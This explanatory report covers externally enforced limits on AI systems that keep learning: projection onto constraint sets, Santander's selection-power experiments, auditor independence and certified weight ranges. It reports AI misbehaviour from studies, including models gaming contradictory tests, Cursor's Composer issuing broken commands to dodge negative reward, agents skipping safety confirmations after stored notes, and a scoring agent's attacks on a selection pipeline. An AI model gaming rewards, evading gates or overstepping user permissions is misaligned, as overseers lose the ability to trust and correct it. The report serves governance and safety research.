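# Externally enforced limits on AI systems that keep learning: who sets them, how they are checked, and whether every update can be covered

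## What it means to limit a system that keeps learning

Most software stays the same until someone writes a new version. A machine-learning system can also change while in use, when its operator retrains it on recent data, it stores notes from earlier tasks, or it gains access to new tools. It may therefore behave differently a month after it passes review, whether the reviewer is a bank's risk department, a medical regulator or an army.

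One approach is to set a limit that must hold whatever the system learns. A *sovereignty constraint* is such a limit on the system's *decision authority*, meaning what the system may decide, select or carry out without further approval. Another party sets the constraint, and the system's own learning cannot alter it.

### A fraud model that changes every week

A payment company whose fraud model declines suspicious card payments might retrain it every week on the latest transactions, because criminals change their methods. Such retraining is ordinary practice. Stripe tells customers that it retrains its custom fraud models as their products, buyers and fraud patterns change. According to an older announcement in Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*, it trained and evaluated new models daily. In the e-commerce system that *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes, a new round of training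 starts automatically when a seven-day average of the main performance indicator drops 5% from its stable level after the previous update.

A reviewer who approves the version running in the first week of March may not know how the second week's version behaves. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, simulated a retraining that introduces a fault that is hard to notice. Their model declines 12.5% of payments. Thirty percent of payments come from a customer segment that has no bearing on fraud and stands in for a legally protected group. After the retraining, the model starts to treat membership of that segment as a sign of fraud. The operator then follows usual practice and adjusts the decline threshold to keep the overall decline rate at 12.5%.

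The overall figures barely change. The decline rate is still 12.5%, and the fraud loss per payment rises from 0.023 to 0.024 (one missed fraud counts as 1), within ordinary noise. But the model now declines 25% of legitimate payments from the segment, up from 11%, and only 5% of everyone else's, down from 11%. The simulation uses synthetic data and a deliberately planted fault, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens, but it does show how a new version can match the old one on every total and still treat people differently.

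Real models show the same gap between average and individual results. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open language models and counted the questions that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed on 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. No single signal for predicting these failures worked best across all tasks and updates.

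Larger jumps occur between major releases. Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, gave 44 model versions the same programming tasks, each with one automatic test that contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass every test only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5 cheated in 80% of attempts, and the next Claude version in the sample, Opus 5, cheated in 2%. In the DeepSeek family, the rate rose from 32% to 95% between consecutive versions in the sample. Predictions of a version's rate based on its predecessor's were off by an average of 18 percentage points. These are separately built models, and retraining one fraud model weekly should normally change its behavior much less. But a company that rents its model from a supplier gets this kind of replacement.

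Freezing the approved version avoids the risk of an unexamined change, but the model then steadily gets worse as conditions change, which in fraud detection means losing money. In tests on fraud data, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) found that a model left unchanged fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods on F1, a score that combines how much fraud a model finds with how many of its alarms are correct. Retrained models stayed 6% to 10% ahead of it, though they declined too.

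### What counts as an update

An *update* is any change to a deployed system's behaviour through new weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts), memory, prompts, tools or code. Discussions of "learning" tend to cover only weights, which is too narrow.

Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code got worse for many users in March and April 2026, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that the model's weights had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to a lower default for how long the model reasons before it answers, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a session, and a new line in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every task) asking for shorter answers. An approval tied to the weights file would have remained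 valid despite these changes.

A system can also keep learning through memory. *Self-evolving agents* carry material over from one task to the next, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists what they may rewrite: weights, stored memories, tool definitions, libraries of skills, workflow rules, and even their own architecture. Text that is harmless in a single conversation can become unsafe once the agent stores it permanently, and worse once it becomes a workflow rule. To isolate the effect of memory, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) held the language model fixed, let only the stored experience grow, and measured how often attacks succeeded before and after. Screening the material for harmful content is not enough, at least where agents train on their own output. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that safety declined even when the self-generated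 training data contained nothing explicitly unsafe, and that a short round of safety training afterwards did not fully restore it.

How often a system can be checked depends on the *update step*, the smallest change at which a check could be made. This ranges from one gradient step, a single small adjustment of the weights during training, to one software release. The coding company Cursor retrains its model Composer on users' reactions and can ship a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. It runs each candidate through a set of evaluations before release. Five hours leaves enough time for automated tests but very little for a committee to review the update. Even automated tests are usually too slow to run at every gradient step, so only simple arithmetic on the parameters is feasible at that level.

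### Constraint sets and projection

The simplest arithmetic of this sort is a cap. Imagine that the payment company runs three fraud models and a learned rule decides what share of payments goes to each. The company does not want to depend on one model, so no share may exceed 0.75. The *constraint set* is the collection of parameter values that the limit permits, here every share from 0 to 0.75. If an update would push the first model's share to 0.80, *projection* replaces that value with the nearest permitted one, and the share goes back to 0.75. In symbols, for a proposed value $y$ and a constraint set $C$,

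$$\Pi_C(y)=\arg\min_{z\in C}\lVert z-y\rVert ,$$

which reads: of all permitted values $z$, take the one closest to $y$. A value already inside the set stays as it is.

With several parameters, the correction has side effects. The shares must add up to 1, so the 0.05 taken from the first model must go to the others. If the update proposed 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the nearest permitted split by straight-line distance is 0.75, 0.175 and 0.075. The weakest model gets 50% more traffic than the update proposed because of how the company measures "nearest".

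Timing matters more. Say the first share starts at 0.70 and each update adds 0.02. With a projection after every update, it climbs to 0.75 and stays there. With a projection only after every tenth update, it passes the cap at the third update and reaches 0.88 at the ninth, while the system is routing real payments. Projection also doesn't change the data, which still favour the first model, so the next update will probably push against the cap again.

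### Where the phrase comes from

The term "sovereignty constraints" comes from De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, two researchers at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Grupo Santander. Their paper *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) described an AI agent's autonomy as a "vector of sovereignty" with separate components for thinking, selecting options and acting, so that an institution could leave thinking unrestricted and limit the other two. Their follow-up, *Selection as Power* (2026), let the system learn under "externally enforced sovereignty constraints", with a projection after every update. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, use "sovereignty boundaries" in a related sense, for limits that keep a system from controlling irreversible decisions, critical resources and the expansion of its own powers.

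When politicians talk about AI sovereignty, they are usually concerned with the dependence of countries and institutions on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services, data and models. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) reviews that debate. It is separate from the question of limiting what AI systems may decide, since a country could own every data centre it uses and still set no such limits. Both issues arise when a state buys military AI from a private supplier.

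### External to what?

"Externally enforced" is the slippery part of the phrase, because people use "external" for at least three things.

In the Santander work, "external" means outside the learning process, so the training algorithm cannot modify the constraint set. The same engineer may well have written both the algorithm and the constraints. This separation protects against a system that drifts past its limit because drifting earns reward, but not against an engineer who raises the limit because the results look better.

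Aldridge and Krawciw propose a ceiling on what a customer-service agent may grant on its own, such as a refund. They want people independent of the agent's developers to set and review the ceiling, though those people can still work for the same company and answer to the same chief executive.

Regulators and the public mostly take external enforcement to mean enforcement by somebody outside the organisation. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that outsiders put little trust in internal audits, partly because companies rarely publish the results. But an outside firm may still lack independence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade goes to a team that reviews its own work, the next to colleagues under the same management, and the one above that to an outside firm that the audited company pays. The highest goes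 to an auditor whom somebody else chooses and pays, and who can enforce a right of access. In most third-party audits of algorithms today, the audited company pays the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and audit work. It also proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. In the audits that *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed from the literature, most of the people involved were neither external nor independent, though about two thirds of those audits were concepts or proposals.

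A limit can be external in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a parliament may ban something, and a company may implement the ban as a penalty in the system's reward. The rule then comes from outside the company but operates inside the learning process, where a large enough reward for something else can outweigh the penalty. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) argues for this reason that finite penalties cannot in general replace hard limits. An engineer and a regulator can therefore disagree about whether a limit is external and both be right, and many arguments about "external control" are of this kind. Different parties can also hold different powers over the same system. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) describes a vendor that runs an agent, and can therefore switch it off, while a customer has authority over what the agent may do.

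### Where a limit can sit

A limit can apply to a system's parameters, to the procedure that updates them, or to its outputs. The fraud model shows how much this choice matters.

Limits on **parameters** need no test cases and no judgement about why a value moved, so they can operate at every update step. In Aldridge and Krawciw's simulation, the fault was one new term in the model's formula. A rule that held this term near zero would have prevented the harm, but only if someone had thought of that customer segment beforehand. A large neural network usually has no such term to restrict, and a permitted range for its weights is informative only if someone has worked out how the network behaves across the whole range. Parameter limits also don't restrict changes made outside the parameters, so all three Claude Code changes would have passed.

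A limit on the **procedure** is a *gate*, which accepts or rejects a proposed update before it takes effect. A gate can cover prompts and code as well as weights, and it can test behaviour directly, but it can miss faults that its tests don't measure. A gate that compared decline rates and fraud losses would have accepted the faulty fraud model, while one that compared false declines by customer segment would have stopped it. Anthropic's deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of testing and the staff's own use of the product. Weeks of internal testing also missed the problem with the prompt change, and a 3% drop on one evaluation appeared only when a broader set was run after users complained. A system that learns from live use can also learn to exploit gaps in how its operator scores it. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid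 command, so those examples never earned a negative reward, and Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

A limit on **outputs** works whatever the cause of the behaviour, so it can stay in place through any kind of update without a new approval. Aldridge and Krawciw's ceiling, for example, lets the agent carry out an action on its own only if the action's value is below a fixed amount. Anything larger goes to a person. They add a second ceiling on the total over a period, because many small refunds can add up to a large loss. Besanson's simulated purchasing agent broke no hard rule in 50 runs when the rules captured exactly what they were meant to forbid. When he made the rules or their enforcement unreliable, violations rose with the error. He writes that a system whose rules miss a whole class of harmful actions is "auditable against the wrong specification".

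Some harms don't show up in any single output. In the fraud simulation, the model had the authority to make each decision that wrongly declined a payment, and the harm came from the pattern of those decisions. A limit on false declines per segment would address this, but the company learns which payments were fraudulent only weeks later, when disputed charges come back. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz point out in their first paper that an agent drawing up the shortlist for a human decision can leave out the option it scores badly. A filter that examines the shortlist will then find every item acceptable.

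The claim that an AI system operates "within external limits" leaves most of the important facts open. Readers also need to know who sets the limit and whether the system's builders could change it, and who checks that it holds and whether those checkers must rely on what the system or its builders report. They also need to know what happens when the system is updated. The limit may carry over by itself, someone may test the new version against it, or the old approval may stay in force.

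## A bank's experiments: capping how often one agent is chosen

A bank may run several AI agents that can do the same job, such as seven that look for fraud in different ways, and it needs a rule to pick which agent handles each case. A rule that learns from results sends more and more work to whichever agent has done well so far. At Grupo Santander's AI lab, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz studied how to keep such a rule from giving all the work to one agent. Their experiments are small and use synthetic rewards, but they are worth examining in detail because the two researchers wrote down a limit on a learning system's authority, enforced it after every update and published the numbers.

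### Power over the shortlist

Their two 2026 papers on the subject start from *selection power*, an agent's ability to influence an outcome by shaping the range of options, controlling which options reach the decision-maker, or choosing the arguments that accompany them. An agent that draws up a shortlist can use this power while passing every check on its logs, explanations and actions, which the first paper calls *cosmetic alignment*.

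The researchers' vector of sovereignty therefore gives selection a component of its own,

$$\sigma=(\sigma_{\text{cognition}},\ \sigma_{\text{selection}},\ \sigma_{\text{action}}),$$

where cognition is the agent's internal reasoning, selection covers generating, filtering, ranking and presenting options, and action is whatever changes the world outside.

The researchers claim that in many regulated fields with irreversible decisions, selection power is often a bigger source of risk than weak reasoning or badly specified goals. They base this judgement on the structure of such systems and offer no count of incidents.

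Experiments with shopping agents show that the power is real. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave AI models a page of eight products and asked for a good one without saying what "good" meant. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one particular Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time. Some brands of stapler never sold. A product's place on the page changed its chances a lot, and telling the model to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the products' market shares shifted substantially, and the model went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row.

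The order in which offers arrive matters, as does their order on the page. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), every model favoured the first proposal it received. Even the model that spread its choices most widely took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Newer models may choose differently, but whoever set the order of the options for these models controlled a good part of the result.

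### A pipeline that leaves the agent only the scoring

The first paper's remedy is to move selection from the agent to fixed machinery. A component called the Candidate Expansion and Freezing Layer lists the candidates. It has no goal, does not learn, and keeps no memory between runs. It lists more candidates than the task needs to reduce the chance of missing a good one.

A scoring agent then rates the candidates on several dimensions and writes reasons. Its reasoning is unrestricted, but it can't add or remove a candidate. The *reducer* then cuts the list down. It removes candidates that break a hard rule, evens out scores whose spread is suspiciously wide, and drops any candidate that another one beats on every dimension. It also limits how many may come from one category and applies minimum scores. Finally, it draws at random from the remaining candidates, with weights that depend on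 their scores.

The draw needs random numbers that the scoring agent can't foresee, so the system seals them cryptographically before scoring begins and opens them only for the draw. Finally, a *presentation gate* blocks the output unless each option comes with arguments for and against it and the required disclosures. The gate also shuffles the options. If anomalies accumulate, a circuit breaker halts the output until a person has reviewed it.

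De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested this on fifteen tasks in three financial scenarios. They switched individual safeguards off or tightened them, and tried five attacks in which the scoring agent pushed a favoured candidate. An attack counted as successful if it biased the shortlist without triggering a block. With every safeguard on, 45% of attacks succeeded.

Success rates varied widely by type of attack. Inflating a candidate's scores worked in 83.3% of runs across all configurations, and the system blocked the other 16.7%. This attack therefore worked every time the system produced any output, even with the step that evens out such scores active. Setting all scores just above the minimum worked in 75% of runs, while attempts to influence the order of presentation never worked. Showing the scoring agent the random numbers in advance did not change the overall success rate. The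 paper reports more success for attacks that probe the randomness, so other attacks must have done worse.

The pipeline also left selection heavily concentrated. By the paper's index, the most favoured candidate made the shortlist in more than 81% of baseline runs. The researchers say they wanted to stop an agent from guaranteeing an outcome, not to equalise chances. That aim is reasonable, but they don't say how much concentration would be too much, and they have no formal proof that the safeguards hold.

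### Adding a reward

No part of that pipeline learns, but the lab had already tried a single controlled change to a decision rule. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) had six AI modules judge six technical proposals, then allowed one revision of the rule that combined the verdicts. The revised rule accepted three proposals instead of two and still met all the fixed conditions. The experiment was run only once, and the researchers disclaim any statistical significance.

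The follow-up on selection power goes from one revision to 250 in a row. Each step runs as follows:

1. A task arrives, drawn at random from the variants of a scenario.
2. The selection rule picks an agent according to its current probabilities.
3. That agent does the task.
4. An evaluator awards +1 for a correct result and −1 for a wrong one.
5. The learning algorithm uses the reward to propose new values for the parameters of the scoring step and of the reducer.
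6. Projection corrects any proposed value that breaks a limit.

With $\theta$ for the scoring parameters and $\phi$ for the reducer parameters, steps 5 and 6 amount to

$$\theta_{t+1}=\Pi_{C}\left(\theta_t+\alpha\,g_t\right),\qquad \phi_{t+1}=\Pi_{G}\left(\phi_t+\beta\,h_t\right).$$

Here $g_t$ and $h_t$ are the directions of change that the latest reward favours, and the learning rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how far each update moves. $C$ and $G$ are the constraint sets, which the learning algorithm can't edit.

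The sets require a minimum exploration probability of 0.1, so that the rule keeps trying agents other than the one it usually chooses. They also cap concentration, require at least two categories of candidate, and limit the spread of the scores to 0.18.

The paper measures concentration by the probability of the likeliest agent,

$$SC_t=\max_i P_t(A_i).$$

With seven equally likely agents this would be about 0.14, and at 1 the rule always picks the same agent.

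A further measure, *governance debt*, is the share of steps that trigger a safeguard. The first paper used the term for the share of runs that ended in a block or in no action. In the follow-up, it mostly measures how often projection has to correct the learner. High debt shows that the rewards keep pushing the learner past the limit, but not how far past, since a correction from 0.751 to 0.75 counts as much as one from 0.95.

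### One step with three agents

Suppose three agents have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 of being chosen, and the first one gets a task and does it well. One simple rule for updating these probabilities is the gradient bandit algorithm, which *Small steps no more* (2025) analyses. It keeps a score for each agent and makes each agent's probability proportional to the exponential of its score (softmax). After a reward of +1, it raises the chosen agent's score by $\eta(1-p)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p$ is that agent's probability, and lowers every other agent's score by $\eta$ times its own probability.

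With a learning rate of 1.2, the probabilities become roughly 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07. This rate is unusually high, to make the effect visible. At a rate of 0.05, the first agent's probability would rise only from 0.70 to about 0.705.

Adding a cap of 0.75 moves 0.05 from the first agent to the other two. Splitting it evenly gives the smallest possible sum of squared changes, 0.00375, compared with 0.005 if the second agent received all of it. The projected probabilities are therefore 0.75, 0.155 and 0.095. The first agent still gains from its success, but half as much as under the proposed update, and the third ends up almost where it started. Wang and Lu (2015), in *Projection onto the capped simplex*, give a short exact algorithm for this projection with any number of entries.

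The Santander system, however, projects parameters rather than probabilities, and in the example the parameters are the scores. If projection selects the nearest permitted scores, the same cap gives shares of 0.75, 0.166 and 0.084. The leader's share is the same as before, but the third agent gets about a ninth less work. A bank that cares how the remaining quarter is divided would have to decide how to define "nearest".

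A second complication is that, with softmax scores, there may be more than one nearest permitted point. If the leader is far ahead and its two rivals are tied, raising either rival's score can satisfy the cap at the same distance, so the programmer has to add a tie-breaking rule. Giving each parameter its own range avoids this problem, because projection then moves any value outside its range to the nearest edge and leaves the others unchanged. Projection onto certified weight ranges in neural networks works this way, and the difficulty there is finding safe ranges.

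### What 250 steps produced

The experiments used seven agents with fixed profiles for properties such as risk, stability and speed. The three scenarios were fraud detection, monitoring of payments infrastructure, and analysis for quarterly business reviews, each with five task variants. The researchers tested learning rates of 0.01 and 0.05 and averaged the results over several random starts. The evaluator never misjudged a result.

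For comparison, they ran the same learner without projection and two rules that don't learn. One was the governed selection rule with its parameters frozen. The other took the agents with the highest combined score and ignored diversity. For the rules that learn, the results below use a learning rate of 0.05.

| Scenario | Selection rule | Mean reward | Final concentration | Governance debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
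| Fraud detection | Frozen | 0.222 | 0.269 | 0 |
| | Highest score, no learning | 0.422 | 0.268 | 0 |
| | Learning without limits | 0.362 | 1.000 | 0 |
| | Learning with projection | 0.358 | 0.942 | 0.004 |
| Payments monitoring | Frozen | 0.165 | 0.222 | 0 |
| | Highest score, no learning | 0.436 | 0.219 | 0 |
| | Learning without limits | 0.374 | 0.985 | 0 |
| | Learning with projection | 0.372 | 0.950 | 0.188 |
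| Business reviews | Frozen | 0.239 | 0.217 | 0 |
| | Highest score, no learning | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0 |
| | Learning without limits | 0.283 | 0.442 | 0 |
| | Learning with projection | 0.283 | 0.442 | 0 |

In fraud detection, the learner without limits ended up choosing one agent every time. With projection, the final rate was 0.942. In payments, the final rate was 0.985 without limits and 0.950 with projection. In the business reviews, both learners finished with identical figures because the limit never took effect.

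The paper concludes that learning without constraints lets one agent dominate completely, and that projection prevents this. The fraud results fit that conclusion, but the business review results don't, because even the unlimited learner stopped at 0.442. The paper doesn't explain why. The agents may have been closer in quality there, which would also explain why always taking the highest score gained so little over the frozen rule.

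### Did authority stay bounded?

The paper calls selection authority bounded because concentration stayed below 1 in every run with projection. This is a very weak test. If the probabilities come from a softmax, no agent's probability can reach exactly 1 while its score is finite. The unlimited learner in payments also stayed below 1.

A stronger test would compare the final values with the maximum concentration allowed. The paper lists this limit among its constraints but gives no number for it. A reader can work out what the limit should be from the minimum exploration probability, which the paper gives as 0.1.

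If every agent must keep a probability of at least 0.1, the six agents behind the leader hold at least 0.60 between them, and the leader can have at most 0.40. All three scenarios ended above 0.40. The business reviews reached 0.442 without triggering any correction, so the limit can't have worked this way with all seven agents in the draw. A smaller draw wouldn't explain the other two scenarios, because they ended above 0.90, the most the leader could have with only two candidates.

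The other common approach sets aside 10% of choices for exploration and spreads them evenly over all the agents, including the leader. The leader's share can then be at most $0.9+0.1/7$, or about 0.914. The final shares were again above the maximum, at 0.942 for fraud detection and 0.950 for payments.

The result would fit the limit if the system spread the exploration share over only two candidates, since the ceiling would then be $0.9+0.1/2=0.95$, exactly where payments finished. This is a guess, and the limit may instead have applied to parameters that don't translate directly into probabilities. Either way, the published set-up doesn't show whether the system obeyed its own limit, which is the first thing an outside checker would want to know.

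The governance debt raises a similar question. In payments, 0.188 means that a safeguard acted in about 47 of the 250 steps, as expected of a learner that keeps hitting a cap. In fraud detection, 0.004 means that a safeguard acted in only one step of 250, yet the limited learner's concentration averaged 0.669 over the whole run, against 0.742 without limits. That gap could be due to a single early correction that changed the rest of the run, to chance, or to corrections that the debt figure leaves out. We can't tell which from the table, because it gives averages without any measure of spread.

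Even if the cap worked exactly as intended, it was loose. Concentration in fraud detection began at about 0.26 and rose 92% as much with the limited learner as with the unlimited one. At the end, the other six agents shared 5.8% of the choices, or about one task in a hundred each if they shared equally. An agent that had become better than the leader would therefore rarely get a chance to show it.

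$SC_t$ can also miss heavy concentration, because it is calculated from a probability distribution that a selection rule may not draw from. In fraud detection, always choosing the agent with the highest score gives a final $SC_t$ of only about 0.27, although the paper's own plots show that this rule sends most of the work to one agent from the start. A cap on $SC_t$ would therefore allow this rule. A limit on each agent's actual share of the work, which the researchers also plot, would be harder to get around.

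### What the limit cost and what it bought

Because rewards are +1 or −1, the limited learner's mean reward of 0.358 in fraud detection corresponds to 67.9% correct results. The unlimited learner got 68.1% right, so projection lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. The drop was even smaller in payments. The paper presents this as evidence that a system can keep learning under a limit. The figures are consistent with that, but a limit this loose could hardly have lowered accuracy much.

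Learning clearly beat the frozen rule, which got 61% right in fraud detection. However, the rule that always took the highest score got 71% right there without learning, and it had the best mean reward in all three scenarios. The learners might have caught up later, since the averages include the early steps, when they were still trying out agents, but the paper gives no separate rewards for the final steps. A bank looking only at this table would have little reason to accept the risks of a rule that learns.

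There would also be little reason to want a cap, because the evaluator never erred, the mix of tasks stayed the same and no agent got worse. Under those conditions, nearly every task should go to the best agent. *Small steps no more* proved that the gradient bandit algorithm eventually converges on the best action with any constant learning rate, as long as no two actions have the same average reward. The Santander learner is more complicated, but what its designers describe as collapse may partly be the learner correctly favouring the best agent.

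The same proof qualifies the paper's description of this collapse as "irreversible", because it shows that the gradient bandit never entirely stops trying a second action. But "eventually" can mean a very long time, and the theorem assumes that average rewards don't change. In a bank, average rewards do change, and a learner that almost always chooses the same action would take a long time to detect it.

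Real systems also send most of their work to one model when its quality doesn't justify it. A *router* is a program that decides which language model should answer each query, much as the Santander rule decides which agent gets a task. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, tested routers on a benchmark with eleven models. When the budget was generous, several routers sent nearly every query to GPT-4, the most expensive model. A perfect router, which knew all the results in advance and chose the cheaper model in a tie, used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries.

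Lai and colleagues traced this pattern to a general preference for expensive models. They examined cases where a cheap and an expensive model did equally well, and split each router's score into the model's average and a part specific to the query. One regression-based router preferred the expensive model in 97.6% of these cases. It did so in 98.6% when using only the averages, and in about half when using only the query-specific part. The router had learned that GPT-4 is good in general, but much less about which queries need it.

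Their own remedy was to change the training objective so that the cheaper model ranks higher when quality is equal. They found that simply removing the general preference often led to worse answers. A cap on GPT-4's share would also make some answers worse, because it would sometimes keep GPT-4 from receiving queries that only it can answer. But a cap works even if the training objective is wrong, and a party that doesn't trust the objective, or can't see it, could still impose one. This is the best argument for the Santander approach, but the experiments don't test it, because their evaluator was always right.

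### Who set the limit, and who checked it

The researchers chose the constraint sets and also designed the learner, the rewards and the measures, so the limit was external only to the learning algorithm. Neither paper gives banks a method for choosing a cap. The first leaves the acceptable level of concentration to each institution's risk tolerance, and the follow-up lists calibration by institutions as future work.

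No outside party checked the results. Santander has released 11 of its AI projects as open-source software, and one of them, mech-gov-framework, includes hard gates and sealed random numbers like those in the first paper. The learning experiments don't appear in any of the project descriptions. The papers don't describe a live deployment, where bank supervisors' rules on checking models would matter.

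The limit carries over to each update without a new approval, because projection follows every change to the parameters. This is the strongest feature of the design, but it covers only the rule that picks the agents. The seven agents themselves never changed in the experiments. If a supplier replaced the leading agent with a new version, that version would take over up to 95% of the work before the evaluator had assessed any of its results. Even a perfect evaluator would need time to shift the work to other agents.

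The researchers acknowledge that real evaluators can be noisy, biased or late, and that learning from such feedback could concentrate work on agents the evaluator systematically overrates. Projection would still hold the most-chosen agent to its cap, but that agent would be the wrong one. The researchers don't know whether their constraints would be enough in that case. They also leave open whether the constrained learner always settles or might oscillate, and they did not test agents that collude.

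Their last concern is how much computation projection would take in larger systems. The amount looks manageable for a plain cap on probabilities. *Fast Projection onto the Capped Simplex* (2021) replaced an algorithm whose running time grows as the square of the number of entries. Its new method, based on Newton's method, was much faster when the entries stayed within a moderate range. Projection is harder for limits on the parameters themselves, because several limits can interact and the permitted region can have an awkward shape. A test with seven agents and four limits gives little indication of how much computation such a projection would take in a system with millions of parameters.

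## Certified ranges for a neural network's weights

Projecting each weight onto its own range, or *clamping*, takes little computation even with millions of weights, since a program only has to compare each weight with two numbers. The Santander researchers chose a minimum exploration rate. Finding safe ranges for weights is harder, because small changes to many weights can remove behaviour that the developer deliberately trained.

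### Harmless data, harmful results

Language models learn to refuse harmful requests in a late stage of training. Companies can then adapt a model to their own work by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on their own examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on 100 ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests in a standard test set that Llama 3.1 8B complied with rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. A version of Llama trained on about 10,000 additional examples of refusals went from 0% to 59.6%.

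These runs changed every weight, and they damaged Llama's general abilities. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, which a company would probably notice. But Qwen's fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, so a model can lose most of its refusals and keep most of its other abilities. LoRA is a common and gentler method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Llama trained this way complied with 2.4% of harmful requests after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

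Ten safety examples were enough to repair the damage, bringing compliance back to 0% after the 100-example runs. Guo and colleagues traced the fault to the last layers of the network. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. Safety training was less effective in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, where it raised the rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

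### Changes that leave the weights alone

An agent can also become less cautious without any change to its weights. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents trivial coding tasks, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded the note into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing a payment system. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in under 1% of cases. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

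Most notes dropped the context in which the user had given permission. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction. A note's breadth did not reliably predict how often the agent acted unsafely, so screening for broad notes would not solve the problem. Agents given the raw transcript of the chore instead of a note also acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* measured several other routes. A coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it saved strategies from three rounds of programming tasks. Automatic optimisation of another agent's workflow cut its refusals from 36.3% to 5.6%. When agents built a tool for one task and reused it in a second, they handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. *SEABench* (2026) criticises this work for comparing before-and-after totals without tracing the failures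 to particular changes. *The Memory Trap* provides stronger evidence on this point because it ran the same models on the same tasks with and without the notes.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* found that agents in a simulated household became less safe as they retrieved more past experiences, even though each experience was harmless by itself.

Screening an agent's memory can help when the stored material is itself harmful. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mixed malicious tasks into an agent's early work and let it save what it had done as reusable skills. In 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method, the harm reappeared in a new session that contained only harmless requests. Checking each skill when the agent saved it, and again when a later task retrieved it, cut the share of harmful results in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%.

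### A region in which every model passes

Changes to weights, unlike changes to notes, are open to a mathematical guarantee. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, work out how far the weights may move before anyone proposes an update. The researchers, from Imperial College London and EPFL in Lausanne, define a *locally invariant domain*: a connected region $T$ of weight values that contains the current weights and in which every model meets a stated requirement,

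$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\theta',x,y)\right]\le\delta\quad\text{for every }\theta'\in T .$$

Here $\theta'$ is any set of weights in the region, and $\phi$ measures the error in the model's answer to input $x$ when the right answer is $y$. A simple version of $\phi$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average is over the original task's data, and $\delta$ is the highest average error allowed. With this version of $\phi$ and $\delta=0.1$, every model in the region gets at least 90% of the original task right.

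A region that contains only the current weights meets this definition but permits no learning, so the researchers look for the largest region they can certify. They use a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight, though some other verifiers certify a ball around the current weights. The box serves as the constraint set, and the program clamps the weights into it after an update.

The guarantee holds whatever data or algorithm produced the update, even if an attacker chose the data. It can also hold at every gradient step if the program clamps the weights after each one. It doesn't ensure that the model will do well on its new task.

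### An example with two weights

For example, a fraud model scores a payment as $w_1a+w_2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are two facts about the payment, and declines it if the score exceeds 1. The trained weights are 0.6 and 0.2. The model must decline a fraudulent test payment with $a=2$ and $b=1$, which scores 1.4, and approve a legitimate one with $a=1$ and $b=1$, which scores 0.8.

If each weight can move by up to $r$ in either direction, the fraudulent payment's score could drop as low as $1.4-3r$, and the legitimate payment's could rise as high as $0.8+2r$. The legitimate payment's score reaches the threshold first, at $r=0.1$, so the certified ranges are 0.5 to 0.7 for the first weight and 0.1 to 0.3 for the second. The real method can give each weight a range of a different width.

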